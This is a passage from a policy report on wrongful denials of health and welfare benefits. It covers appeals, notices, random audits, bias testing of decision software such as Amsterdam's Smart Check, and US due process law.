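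In *Rationing by Inconvenience* (Yaver, 2024), a survey of 1,340 US adults, poorer people were less likely to appeal. *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, from the Scholars Strategy Network, reports a gap of nine percentage points between people earning $25,000 and $100,000. People who underestimated how often appeals succeed were also less likely to appeal. Among those who did appeal, Black Medicaid patients and people in worse health won less often.

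Insurers' own records show a similar income gap. Michal Horný and colleagues studied 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that patients with household incomes below $50,000 were less likely to have a denial challenged and less likely to win. Their challenges succeeded 48% of the time, slightly less than the 52% for patients with incomes above $100,000, according to HealthExec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*.

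Horný's team also found that patients from racial and ethnic minorities challenged fewer denials than white patients but won more often. This differs from Yaver's result for Black Medicaid patients, though the two studies cover different types of insurance. One explanation the researchers offer is that some minority patients challenged only the most obvious mistakes. If so, their high success rate means they gave up on many denials they could have reversed.

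The records don't show whether the patient or the clinic challenged the denial. If low-income patients use clinics with fewer billing staff, teaching patients about their rights would close only part of the gap.

### A notice people can act on

For its report, MACPAC interviewed officials, insurers, doctors and patient groups, and held focus groups with people who had appealed. Most participants had not understood why their plan refused them. One patient's letter said the service was not medically necessary, when the problem was that the doctor's office had left out a document, so the patient could have argued about medical need for months without fixing the problem.

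Insurers told the commission that it is hard to explain a clinical decision at a sixth-grade reading level, and that some states require legal citations throughout the letter. Even with these constraints, a letter can name the missing document.

Ruiz Soto's notice gave only "unreported wages in February" as the reason. In a better notice, the agency would say that the state wage database lists $1,900 for "Ana Ruiz" in February, name the employer, and ask for payslips or a letter if the wages aren't hers. She would know at once that the agency had confused her with someone else.

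The notice could also state how often appeals succeed, since Yaver found that people who underestimate their chances appeal less. Printing the figure would cost almost nothing. Yaver's finding is a correlation, though, so an agency should test the change by adding the figure to a random half of its letters and comparing how many people in each group appeal.

A clear denial letter doesn't help if it arrives too late. Some focus group members received theirs with too little time left to appeal, and others never received one. Caregivers had trouble because the plan mailed the letter to the patient's address. MACPAC recommends that plans offer electronic notices as well as mailed ones.

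### Payment and time limits during an appeal

When a Medicaid plan cuts a service it had already approved, the patient can keep receiving it until the appeal is over if they ask within ten days of the date on the notice or before the cut takes effect, whichever is later. The patient has 60 days to appeal. Someone who receives the letter on day six and appeals on day 20 has a valid appeal but may have lost the service in the meantime.

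Fear of repayment also discourages people from keeping their care during an appeal. If the patient loses, the plan may recover the cost of that care in states that allow this in ordinary Medicaid. A person who received $1,000 of home care a week during a ten-week appeal could in theory owe $10,000. Yet some of the people MACPAC interviewed, including state officials, had never heard of a plan collecting such a debt. A state that never intends to collect could rule out repayment, so that patients would have one less reason to give up their care.

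Nobody knows how many people use this protection, because federal rules don't require states to count them. It also doesn't help new applicants, who have no payments to continue. If Ruiz Soto was applying for the first time, she went without the benefit for the 76 days between the letter and the reversal.

New applicants depend more on how quickly the appeal is decided. A Medicaid plan has 30 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases, and the state must issue a hearing decision within 90 days of the original appeal. Private insurance can also be slow. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, nearly 80% of people who had challenged a prior authorization denial and received an answer said it took at least two weeks.

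Even a few days can be too long for a hospital patient to wait for an appeal decision. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, cites federal findings that patients refused a place in a nursing facility waited an average of six days for a decision and 17% waited ten days or more. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* notes that many patients pay for each extra day in the hospital.

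A time limit on appeals also needs a consequence for the agency that misses it. Missouri's software denied food aid when the 30-day limit passed without an interview. An appeals unit could instead pay the claimant from the day its own deadline passes until it reaches a decision.

### Who decides the appeal

Federal rules require a Medicaid plan to give the appeal to someone with the right clinical expertise who took no part in the original denial. That person still acts for the plan, and members of MACPAC's focus groups did not trust the process. Some people MACPAC interviewed said plans' phone staff had discouraged patients from appealing. State-commissioned reviews had found plans breaking appeals rules in 25 of the 46 states MACPAC checked.

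A new reviewer who sees only the faulty wage record would probably refuse Ruiz Soto, as the first reviewer did. The same could happen if the appeals unit used the original software to summarize the file. An independent decision therefore requires both a new reviewer and a new source of facts, such as a call to the employer.

In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, contrasts this with Medicaid, where patients must request a state hearing that may be difficult to navigate. Patients took only 2% of upheld Medicaid denials to a hearing in 2019. Healthcare Dive reports that 14 of the 37 states in the inspector general's study also offered an outside medical review, but only 5% of upheld denials went to one. Some patients who didn't appeal further may have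 accepted that the plan was right, but probably not nearly all of them.

The inspector general has suggested that automatic forwarding makes insurers take first appeals more seriously, which might explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturn more denials than Medicaid plans. This is plausible, since an insurer that expects outside review has a reason to concede weak cases early. But automatic forwarding can't explain all of the difference. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers bound by the same forwarding rule overturned from 51% (Kaiser) to 95.5% (Centene) of appealed denials. UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid in 2025 without automatic forwarding.

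Appeal outcomes also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for nursing facility care at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. For rehabilitation hospitals, under the same forwarding rule, insurers overturned only 43% of appealed denials. The most likely explanation is that the original nursing facility denials were unusually weak. The highest overturn rate, 97%, was for denials by UnitedHealth's naviHealth. But these denials concerned whether a patient could enter a facility, not how long they could stay, so the rate doesn't show that naviHealth's nH Predict tool caused them.

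Federal rules also limit outside review in private insurance to denials based on medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which cites a study that put these at 5% of all denials. A patient denied because the insurer confused them with someone else might have no right to an outside review, even though an outsider could settle the dispute in minutes.

### Help with the case

An appeal often needs letters and records from several doctors, so patients rely on clinics, legal aid lawyers and ombudsman offices. Several participants in MACPAC's focus groups learned only from a legal aid organization that they could keep their services during the appeal.

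Thirty-one states and Washington, DC, also have consumer assistance programs, though the federal funding for them has ended. The Commonwealth Fund reports that the programs recovered more than $18 million for patients in the first year of that funding. Connecticut's recovered $4.3 million in 2021. These totals don't show what the same patients would have recovered without help. The programs may also attract people who were already determined to appeal and miss those who think appealing is pointless.

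### Five ways a challenge can fail

Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, argues in *Beyond Explanation* that laws on automated decisions concentrate on giving people reasons, although a reason alone doesn't let anyone show that a decision was wrong. Stewart lists five "contestation failures". Most of the paper's examples come from credit, hiring and online platforms, but benefit cases fit them too:

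1. **Opacity.** The person doesn't know why they were refused. Idaho at first kept the formula behind its care budgets secret.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** The person gets a reason but can't check it. Ruiz Soto's letter mentioned wages but did not show whose they were.
3. **Evidence without a forum.** The person can show the mistake but has nowhere to take it. In Medicare's pilot, a patient can't formally appeal a refusal until the clinic has provided the treatment and had its claim denied.
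4. **A forum without standards.** Reviewers can decide as they like, without published criteria or precedents. Australians with a Robodebt could not cite the tribunal's unpublished rulings.
5. **Standards without remedies.** The person wins and nothing changes. Michigan kept taking Jason Doss's wages after a judge had ordered it to suspend collections.

Stewart is mainly concerned with explanations given without evidence. Medicaid patients have a partial remedy, because a plan must give them their case file on request, including any evidence it considered for the appeal. That would be enough for Ruiz Soto. But if a formula set someone's care hours, the file might contain only their questionnaire answers and the resulting number, so they couldn't tell whether the formula was sound.

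### What 168 cases show about access to evidence

To test the importance of evidence, Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. The disputes covered seven areas, including government benefits and healthcare, and most were lawsuits or regulatory actions. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a court victory, an order to change the system or a regulator's finding against the organization.

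Of the 120 disputes that had ended, people with full or partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Four people or groups received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers rarely file cases they can't prove, so many hopeless disputes never enter the data. People who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it ends. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, and the claim's strength would then explain both the access and the win.

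Stewart's sorting of the cases makes the problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are a sign of a good case, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. One person did all the sorting. With only 11 cases in the group without access, the true success rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%.

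Ordinary benefit appeals may also work differently. Stewart acknowledges that the collection may miss administrative appeals, which are how most people challenge a denial. Medicare Advantage patients won about 380,000 appeals in 2024, and very few can have examined an insurer's software. They won because a doctor's notes or a missing document settled the question. Access to the agency's evidence matters most when no such document could do so, as with Idaho's secret formula.

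### A right to test the decision

Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation", which would let people refused by an algorithm run it again with different inputs. They would have 30 days to ask for access to a test copy of the version that made the decision. They could try up to 50 variations and see how the score changed, but not how the software worked inside.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old named Maria scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. Any of four results would be grounds for an appeal:

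- The change turns a refusal into an acceptance, as it did for Maria.
- The person's rank moves by more than 15 percentile points.
- The rank moves by more than 5 points when the person was already close to the threshold.
- At least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

The organization would not have to reverse the decision automatically, but it would have to justify the difference.

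Ruiz Soto could use such a test to enter her name with one surname, then with the other. If the $1,900 appeared only under "Ruiz", she would have found the fault herself. This would work only if the test copy included the program that matches people to wage records. A copy of the scoring model alone would use the false wages as input and return the same score each time.

The proposal has other weaknesses. An organization could make the test copy behave better than the real system, so Stewart recommends surprise audits by regulators. If a language model made the decision, a claimant could use up many of the 50 tries finding out whether a difference in results was random. Because fraudsters could use the tests to learn what the software flags, Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud detection systems. People in the position of Michigan's unemployed would then need professional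 help again.

Stewart proposes running a standard set of 10 to 15 checks whenever someone requests a test and reporting the results in plain language. But people who don't appeal probably won't request a test either, so an agency could run the checks on every proposed denial before sending the letter.

### From one reversal to everyone affected

When Ruiz Soto wins, the agency could record the reason as "new evidence received" or as "wages belonged to another person". Both are true, but if staff choose "new evidence", it will look as though she caused the problem by not sending her payslips earlier, and nobody will examine the matching program.

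If the agency records which input was wrong, it can turn one reversal into a wider correction:

1. An analyst checks whether the cause could affect other people.
2. The agency stops the faulty program from causing further denials.
3. It searches its log for past decisions with the same cause.
4. Staff decide those cases again and pay the people who were eligible, without waiting for them to appeal.

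In the running example, people with two surnames file 120 appeals a year. If the agency investigated after three reversals with the same cause, it would have enough cases about nine days after results started to arrive. The search would return at most 16,000 denials, the number the agency issues to this group each year. Deciding them all again at $20 a review would cost $320,000, or about $53 for each of the 6,000 wrongful denials.

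Only sending people a letter inviting them to reapply would waste much of this work, because most of them did not respond to the original denial. After the faulty Medicaid renewals of 2023, states had to restore people's coverage.

A rule that requires a search only after a formal ruling would also be easy to avoid. An agency could prevent a ruling by quietly paying each person who appeals, much as Australia's government conceded Robodebt cases one at a time. The duty to search should therefore apply to concessions too.

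Regulators have made only a tentative start. In its report on nursing facilities, HHS OIG said the high overturn rate raised concerns about denials that nobody had appealed, and it urged CMS to fix the problems in the first reviews. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. In Medicaid, federal rules don't require states to collect the results of appeals to plans. Some states do more than the rules require, and MACPAC found that officials in one of them discovered through monitoring denials that their own policy was unclear, and corrected it.

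A promise of reform may not be enough either. Pi and colleagues found that victories in the disputes they studied were often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep pressing an organization while it makes the changes.

### Appeals written by AI

Doctors increasingly use AI to prepare coverage requests and appeals, and *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to use it too. According to Stanford Health Policy, Mello and colleagues say AI can draft an appeal from a patient's medical record, make an insurer's letter easier to understand and predict which denials are most likely to be overturned.

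Software that drafts appeal letters could help people who lack time or don't know whom to contact. It does less for those who don't realize they can appeal, or who think appealing is pointless, because they may never use it. The software can also get medical facts wrong, and a letter that describes a treatment the patient never had could cause a valid appeal to fail. A patient should check every factual claim against the record before sending the letter.

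A high success rate advertised by a company that sells such a tool means little without a comparison. Winning 80% of customers' Medicare Advantage appeals would be no better than the average in 2024. For nursing facility denials, 80% would be well below average. A company can also raise its rate by turning away weak cases or by counting only customers who report back. A fair test would give the tool to a random half of a group of people who want to appeal the same kind of denial, then compare how many in each half get their care.

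If the tools work, reviewers will have many more appeals to read. In the running example, 2,020 people appeal each year, all of them wrongly denied. Suppose AI made appealing so easy that half of the 25,000 wrongly denied people appealed, along with a tenth of the 200,000 correctly denied. The agency would receive 32,500 appeals a year and, at an hour each, would need about 20 full-time reviewers instead of one or two.

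With AI's help, the number of corrected mistakes could rise from 2,020 to 12,500, so six times as many eligible people would get their benefit, even as the overturn rate fell from 100% to 38%. A manager who watched only the overturn rate might notice the many bad appeals and miss this gain.

Without more reviewers, the backlog could cancel out much of this gain, as it did for Missouri's food aid applicants. An agency might then be tempted to let AI judge the appeals too. If it used a model similar to the one that made the denials, the same people could lose twice. Approve-only automation would be safer here too, with software granting clear cases, such as when a missing payslip has arrived. The agency could also replace the letter with a short form where claimants state which fact is wrong and which document shows it. A reviewer could check the form in minutes, even if the claimant would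 otherwise have used software to write a long letter.

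## How can errors be found among people who never appeal?

Even if AI helped half of the wrongly denied people in the running example to appeal, the other 12,500 would not. To find them, an agency has to reopen denials that nobody challenged or test the software.

### What an overturn rate can't prove

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those. Together, these figures set limits on how many of all denials were wrong. Let a be the appeal rate and o the overturn rate. If every reversal marks a wrongful denial and every upheld denial was correct, the wrongful share of all denials, w, lies within these limits:

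a × o ≤ w ≤ a × o + (1 − a)

The lower limit on the share of denials that were wrongful is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. The upper limit is 97.8%, because it adds the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed. So the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 380,000 to 4 million. The same calculation gives a range of 0.1% to 99.8% for HealthCare.gov plans, where KFF found that appeals are rarer and less successful.

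Neither extreme is likely, because people with strong cases probably appeal more often than people with weak ones. But the estimated share of wrong denials depends heavily on how much more often they appeal. If unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, 45% of all denials would be wrong, compared with 16% if they were wrong a tenth as often. Researchers can't narrow this range by studying one treatment at a time because, as KFF points out, CMS does not collect these figures by type of service.

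The lower limit is also less certain than it seems. If an insurer approves a request after the clinic sends a missing document, the denial was wrongful because the patient was eligible all along, but the insurer made no mistake with the documents it had. In other cases the patient's condition worsens between the denial and the appeal, and both decisions are right. An insurer may also concede a small claim because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. Because of these last two kinds of reversal, the true share could be below 9.3%, while mistakes in upheld denials could put it above 97.8%.

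### Re-deciding denials at random

A small random sample can narrow this range far more than millions of appeal records. In a random denial audit, staff draw denials by lottery and decide each one again in full, whether or not anyone appealed. The wrongful share in the sample is then an estimate of the wrongful share overall. For a simple random sample of n denials with a wrongful share of p, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

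±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The inspector general of the US health department used this approach on 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report, which California Insider cites, found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The formula gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The audit is old and covered only one week, but it narrowed a range of nearly 90 points to about eight.

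### Unemployment insurance audits

The US unemployment insurance program audits its denials every week. Under the US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), each state must randomly sample 150 denials a year of each of three types. Monetary denials go to people with too little past pay or too few hours, separation denials depend on why the person left the job, and nonseparation denials cover most other reasons, such as not looking for work or missing a reporting requirement.

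Independent investigators employed by the state then decide whether each denial was right. O’Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains that they don't rely on the existing file alone but also conduct new interviews and collect new data. Without that step, they would confirm every denial that rested on a false record. The 2023 results were:

| Type of denial | Denials audited | Share wrongful | Share of wrongful denials the state had already fixed |
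|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| Separation | 7,719 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 12.9% | 10.5% |

States issued about 1.4 million monetary and 3.3 million nonseparation denials that year. At these rates, about 590,000 of those denials were wrongful, although one worker can receive several denials. The ordinary process had corrected little by the time of the audit, as the last column shows. Some appeals were probably still pending, because investigators are supposed to finish most cases within 90 days.

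According to the U.S. Department of Labor (2025), the share of separation denials that were wrongful rose from 7.6% in 2002 to 12.4% in 2022. The department has since posted results for 2024. Its index, *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*, lists files by state, cause and responsible party, but none by claimants' sex, age or ethnicity.

The audits also show why denials go wrong. In 45% of the wrongful monetary denials, the state had followed its normal procedures and could not have detected the error. For example, an employer may have wrongly treated a worker as an independent contractor, so no wages appeared in the state's records. In half of the wrongful separation denials, the state had spotted the issue but then taken the wrong action. Better wage data would help with the monetary errors but not much with the separation errors.

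Georgia had a problem much like Ana Ruiz Soto's. About 35% of its monetary denials were wrongful, with a margin of roughly eight points because the sample had only 146 cases. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors. The state could not have detected 73% of the wrongful denials through its normal procedures, and it had fixed none of them before the audit.

Finding a wrongful denial doesn't guarantee payment. O'Rourke reports that Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the wrongful denials that auditors found, probably because state rules had made the decisions final. Workers can also lose money by not filing weekly claims after a denial, since a state pays only for the weeks they claimed. Many would reasonably assume there was no point in continuing to file.

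### The food aid error rate

States also audit samples of cases in which they denied, ended or suspended food aid under SNAP. The resulting case and procedural error rate is easy to misread because it includes procedural faults as well as wrong decisions. In fiscal 2023 the rate was 44.5%, but USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that only 17% of the decisions were inaccurate. Another 2% of files had too little information to tell, and the rest of the 44.5% had other faults, such as a late letter or a missing request for documents. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* likewise counts a correct denial with an unclear notice as an error.

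Quoting the full rate as the share of wrongful denials more than doubles the true figure. The unemployment audits can be misread in a similar way. California made some kind of error in 97% of its monetary denials, but only 26% of those denials were wrongful.

The latest official SNAP case and procedural error rate, for fiscal 2025, is 38.3%, according to the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (NCDHHS, 2026). The rate was 43.8% the year before (NCDHHS, *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*). South Dakota had the lowest rate, at 6.2%, and Georgia the highest, at 75.2%. States' own preliminary figures put the national rate at 36.4% for October 2025 to March 2026. Oklahoma's rate fell from 70% to 18% in a year. A drop that large seems more likely to come from a corrected letter or procedure than from better judgment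 in thousands of separate cases.

Missouri's rate for fiscal 2025 was 20.8%, the tenth lowest of 53 states and territories. Its phone system hung up on applicants, and its software then denied them for missing an interview. An audit can find only breaches of the standard it applies, and this one checks whether the state sent a proper notice of a missed interview. A denial may therefore pass even if the applicant spent two days on hold.

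States also have a stronger reason to reduce payment errors than wrongful denials. The SNAP payment error rate, which USDA (2026) put at 10.62% for fiscal 2025, covers only households that received benefits. From fiscal 2028, states with a rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. Wrongful denials don't raise the rate, so a state could lower it by demanding more documents and refusing more people. The audits of denials would reveal the additional wrongful denials, but their results carry no comparable penalty.

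### An audit of 1,000 denials

Suppose the agency in the running example draws 1,000 of its 225,000 denials at random and investigates each one, calling employers where necessary. It should find roughly the following:

| | Two surnames | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials audited | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 27 | 84 | 111 |
| Share wrongful | 38% | 9% | 11% |
| Margin of error | ±11 points | ±2 points | ±2 points |

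If the software were equally accurate for both groups, about eight of the 71 denials would be wrongful, and chance would almost never produce 27. At two hours per case, the audit would take 2,000 hours, or little more than a year's work for one full-time investigator. By comparison, a year of appeals would bring the agency 120 cases from people with two surnames and give it no reason for concern.

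The agency doesn't have to suspect surnames in advance if its investigators record the cause of each error. The ordinary error rate would account for only one-sixth of the group's wrongful denials. If the matching program caused the rest, about 22 of the 111 wrongful denials would have the same recorded cause, "wages belonged to another person". Someone who read those 22 files together would probably notice the names.

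A group that receives only 0.5% of denials would have about five cases in the sample, too few to show anything but an extreme problem. The agency can draw extra cases from groups it is worried about. With 300 denials of people with two surnames instead of 71, the margin of error would shrink from 11 points to 5.5. The agency would then have to give those cases less weight when it estimated the overall error rate.

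A bigger threat to the result is that investigators won't reach everyone, because some people will have moved since the denial. Suppose investigators found 78 wrongful denials among 700 people and could not settle the other 300 cases. As with unappealed denials, the unsettled denials could all be correct or all be wrongful, so the true share of wrongful denials in the sample could be anywhere from 7.8% to 37.8%. An agency that counted the missing people as correctly denied would report 7.8%, and the less effort it made to find people, the lower its reported rate would tend to be.

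### Searching individual reports for a pattern

An audit takes months, whereas complaints arrive every day. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to monitor complaints as they come in and raise an alarm when one group files too many. For a group that makes up a share μ₀ of everyone who uses a system and a share μ of the reports, the test asks whether:

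μ > β × μ₀

The agency chooses β, the degree of over-representation it will tolerate. With β = 1.2, a group that files 5% of claims is flagged once it clearly files more than 6% of the reports.

The agency wants to check after every report, but repeated checking gives chance many opportunities to cause a false alarm. The simplest version of the test therefore allows a margin that grows with the number of reports, t. It flags a group once the group's reports reach:

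t × β × μ₀ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(N × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

Here N is the number of groups under test, and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. C is ½ in the strictest version. A smaller C gives faster alarms, but the guarantee then holds only approximately.

Another version works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the assumption that the group is not over-represented. Each report multiplies the gambler's money by:

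1 + λ × (x − β × μ₀)

The value of x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, adjusts to past results. The test flags the group when the gambler has N ÷ α dollars, because someone betting against a true assumption would rarely accumulate that much.

The method did well on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues replayed the US reports from 2021 in the order they arrived, with 29 groups and β = 2. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

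Denied mortgages were a harder test. The researchers had to simulate reports, using data on about 183,000 denied applicants and 115 groups, to find groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. When everyone denied a loan filed a report and β was 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after 519 reports on average. The groups it flagged had a true rate of harm about 65% above average. Raising β to 1.8 increased the wait to nearly 10,000 reports.

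### Why the test misses people with two surnames

A flag is evidence of harm only under certain assumptions. The agency must know each group's share of claims, and the basic model also assumes that reports arrive independently from a stable mix of people. The most important assumption concerns how readily people report. If no group files more than b times the average number of reports per person harmed, then a flagged group's rate of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, that minimum is 1.4 times the average.

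This protects the agency against groups that complain too readily, but not against overlooking groups that rarely complain. In the running example, people with two surnames file 5% of claims and 5.94% of appeals, a ratio of 1.19. The lowest β that Dai and colleagues tried was 1.2. After a year, the group has filed 120 appeals, while the first term of the formula alone is 2,020 × 1.2 × 0.05, or 121.2. The group stays below the threshold before the agency even adds the safety margin, and waiting longer doesn't help. (A false alarm could still flag it by luck.)

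Wrongful denials make up 10% of the group's claims, 4.8 times the overall rate of 2.1%. But only 2% of its wrongly denied members appeal, about a quarter of the overall rate of 8.1%, so almost none of the excess harm shows up in the number of appeals. If the agency compared the group's share of appeals with its share of denials instead of its share of claims, the group would even look under-represented, with 7.1% of denials and 5.9% of appeals.

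A lower β would eventually flag this group, but at β = 1.1 the gambler's money would grow so slowly that testing this group alone, with α at 10%, would take about 12,600 appeals even with ideal bets, which is more than six years' worth. If every wrongly denied person filed a report, the group would account for 24% of reports, and the betting version would probably flag it within the first hundred.

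An agency can learn of more errors by accepting reports that take less effort than an appeal, such as a button marked "these aren't my wages". It can also use a random audit to learn how often each group appeals when wrongly denied, and adjust for the difference. Without that adjustment, a high rate of reports from a group is worth investigating, but a low rate is not evidence that the group is being treated fairly. Even a high rate can mislead, because some people are more likely to report than others. In one mortgage simulation where weaker applicants were more likely to report, the first groups flagged had a true rate of harm only 5% above average.

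### When nobody recorded the group

Surnames are on every claim form, so the agency can count them if it thinks to do so. Ethnicity, disability and language are often missing. Dai and colleagues could not check the vaccine reports for differences by race because the reports don't record it. Some agencies avoid collecting such data for fear of misusing it, which is understandable given how the Dutch tax authority used nationality. But without the data, an agency can't directly check whether its software treats groups differently.

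One solution is to survey only the people whose denials are audited, and to keep their answers from the staff and software that decide claims. An audit of 1,000 denials would need only a small survey. But people may refuse to answer, particularly if they have just lost a benefit and suspect the agency of discrimination.

Another way is to estimate group membership from a proxy. US researchers often combine surnames with addresses in a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each group, it multiplies the share of people with a surname who belong to the group by the share of the group who live in a neighborhood, then divides the product by the total for all groups. Suppose 60% of people with a surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, while 0.1% of all A members and 0.3% of all B members live in a neighborhood. The products are 0.06% and 0.12%, so a person with that surname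 and address has a one in three chance of belonging to A.

This method helped reveal a large racial disparity in US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service does not record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated it from names and addresses. The paper found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The range is wide partly because the paper used two ways of handling uncertainty about race, one of which tends to understate the gap and the other to overstate it. Even the low estimate showed a serious disparity, and the agency later acknowledged the problem.

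Errors in a proxy usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the agency in the running example had to guess who has two surnames, and its guess correctly identified 80% of them but also included 5% of everyone else. In the audit of 1,000 denials, it would put 103 people in the two-surname group, including 46 who don't belong there. The measured share of wrongful denials would be 25% in that group and 9.5% among everyone else, compared with true shares of 37.5% and 9.1%. The agency would still see a problem but underestimate it. A proxy can also exaggerate a gap if its errors are related to the outcome, for example if it works best in poor neighborhoods where denials are more common.

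Such estimates are suitable for measuring averages but not for deciding an individual's claim, because a one in three chance that someone belongs to a group does not justify treating them as a member.

### Paired test cases

An agency can also run paired tests, in which it submits two fictitious applications that are identical except for one characteristic and compares the results. Because both applicants are eligible by design, the agency doesn't need to find out afterwards who deserved the benefit. This avoids the selective labels problem, and it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

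Researchers have long used this method to test human officials. For *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017), Hemker and Rink emailed German welfare offices under German, Turkish and Romanian names, asking for help with an application. The offices answered at similar rates, but gave less useful replies to people with foreign names. Denial statistics don't show such differences, because a person who gets a poor answer may not apply.

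Software is easier to test, since an agency can send it thousands of pairs of claims overnight without wasting an official's time. In the running example, 500 pairs of eligible claims that resemble real ones should produce about ten denials among claimants with one surname and 60 among those with two. If a language model makes the decision, each claim needs to be run several times.

The invented claimants also need entries in a test copy of the wage database that list only one of their surnames, as real employers' records often do. If the agency gave both versions of a claimant exactly matching wage records, both would pass, and the test would wrongly clear the software.

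Paired tests also miss bias that doesn't depend on the characteristic being changed. Switching a patient's race would not have changed any score from the algorithm that ranked patients by medical costs, because it didn't use race. Researchers had to compare its scores with patients' actual health to find the bias. Paired tests work best when an agency already suspects that a particular detail, such as a name or an address, affects decisions. A random audit is a good way to find out which details to suspect.

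### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to include these checks from the start. Its welfare department wanted a model to select applications for closer investigation, and officials knew how badly the childcare benefits affair had ended. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a June 2025 investigation published by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project from design to cancellation.

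The model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and past benefits. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city hired outside consultants to examine the work and asked for the views of its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the model because it treated people seeking help as suspects.

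When the developers tested the first version, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no data on nationality. They reduced the gap by reweighting the training data, which changed how much cases from different groups influenced the model. The revised version looked fair enough in testing for the city to try it on real applications.

The trial began in the spring of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications over about three months. Smart Check was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was not much better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000.

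The reweighting had corrected an imbalance in old investigations, and new applicants may have differed from the people in those files. Some of the reversal could also have been chance, because there were so few applications. Whatever the cause, the test on past data had not predicted what the model would do in use, and an agency that relied on that test alone would have put the model into service with evidence that it was fair.

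When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, the decisions stayed with caseworkers, whose past choices had supplied the biased training data. Their selections need the same random audits as the model's. Still, Amsterdam had measured the model against caseworkers before relying on it, and could cancel it before it became routine. Sweden's social insurance agency, by contrast, kept its parental benefit model for years after inspectors criticized it.

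## What does the law require?

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias, though few laws would have required it. Lawmakers and judges in the United States and Europe have mostly focused on giving each person denied benefits a human reviewer, a reason and an appeal. Rules requiring agencies to compare results between groups are rarer and weaker, and some in the United States have recently disappeared.

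### The constitutional right to a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop a person's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The state had to notify the person of its reasons, then let them speak to an impartial official and question the witnesses against them. The official had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result.

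Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government end disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It told judges to weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative work

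The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and that medical reports are less open to dispute than witnesses' accounts. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that George Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his benefits stopped.

Judges don't calculate the result, but the test resembles the earlier formula for when a review is worth its cost. A safeguard is justified if:

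L × Δp > c

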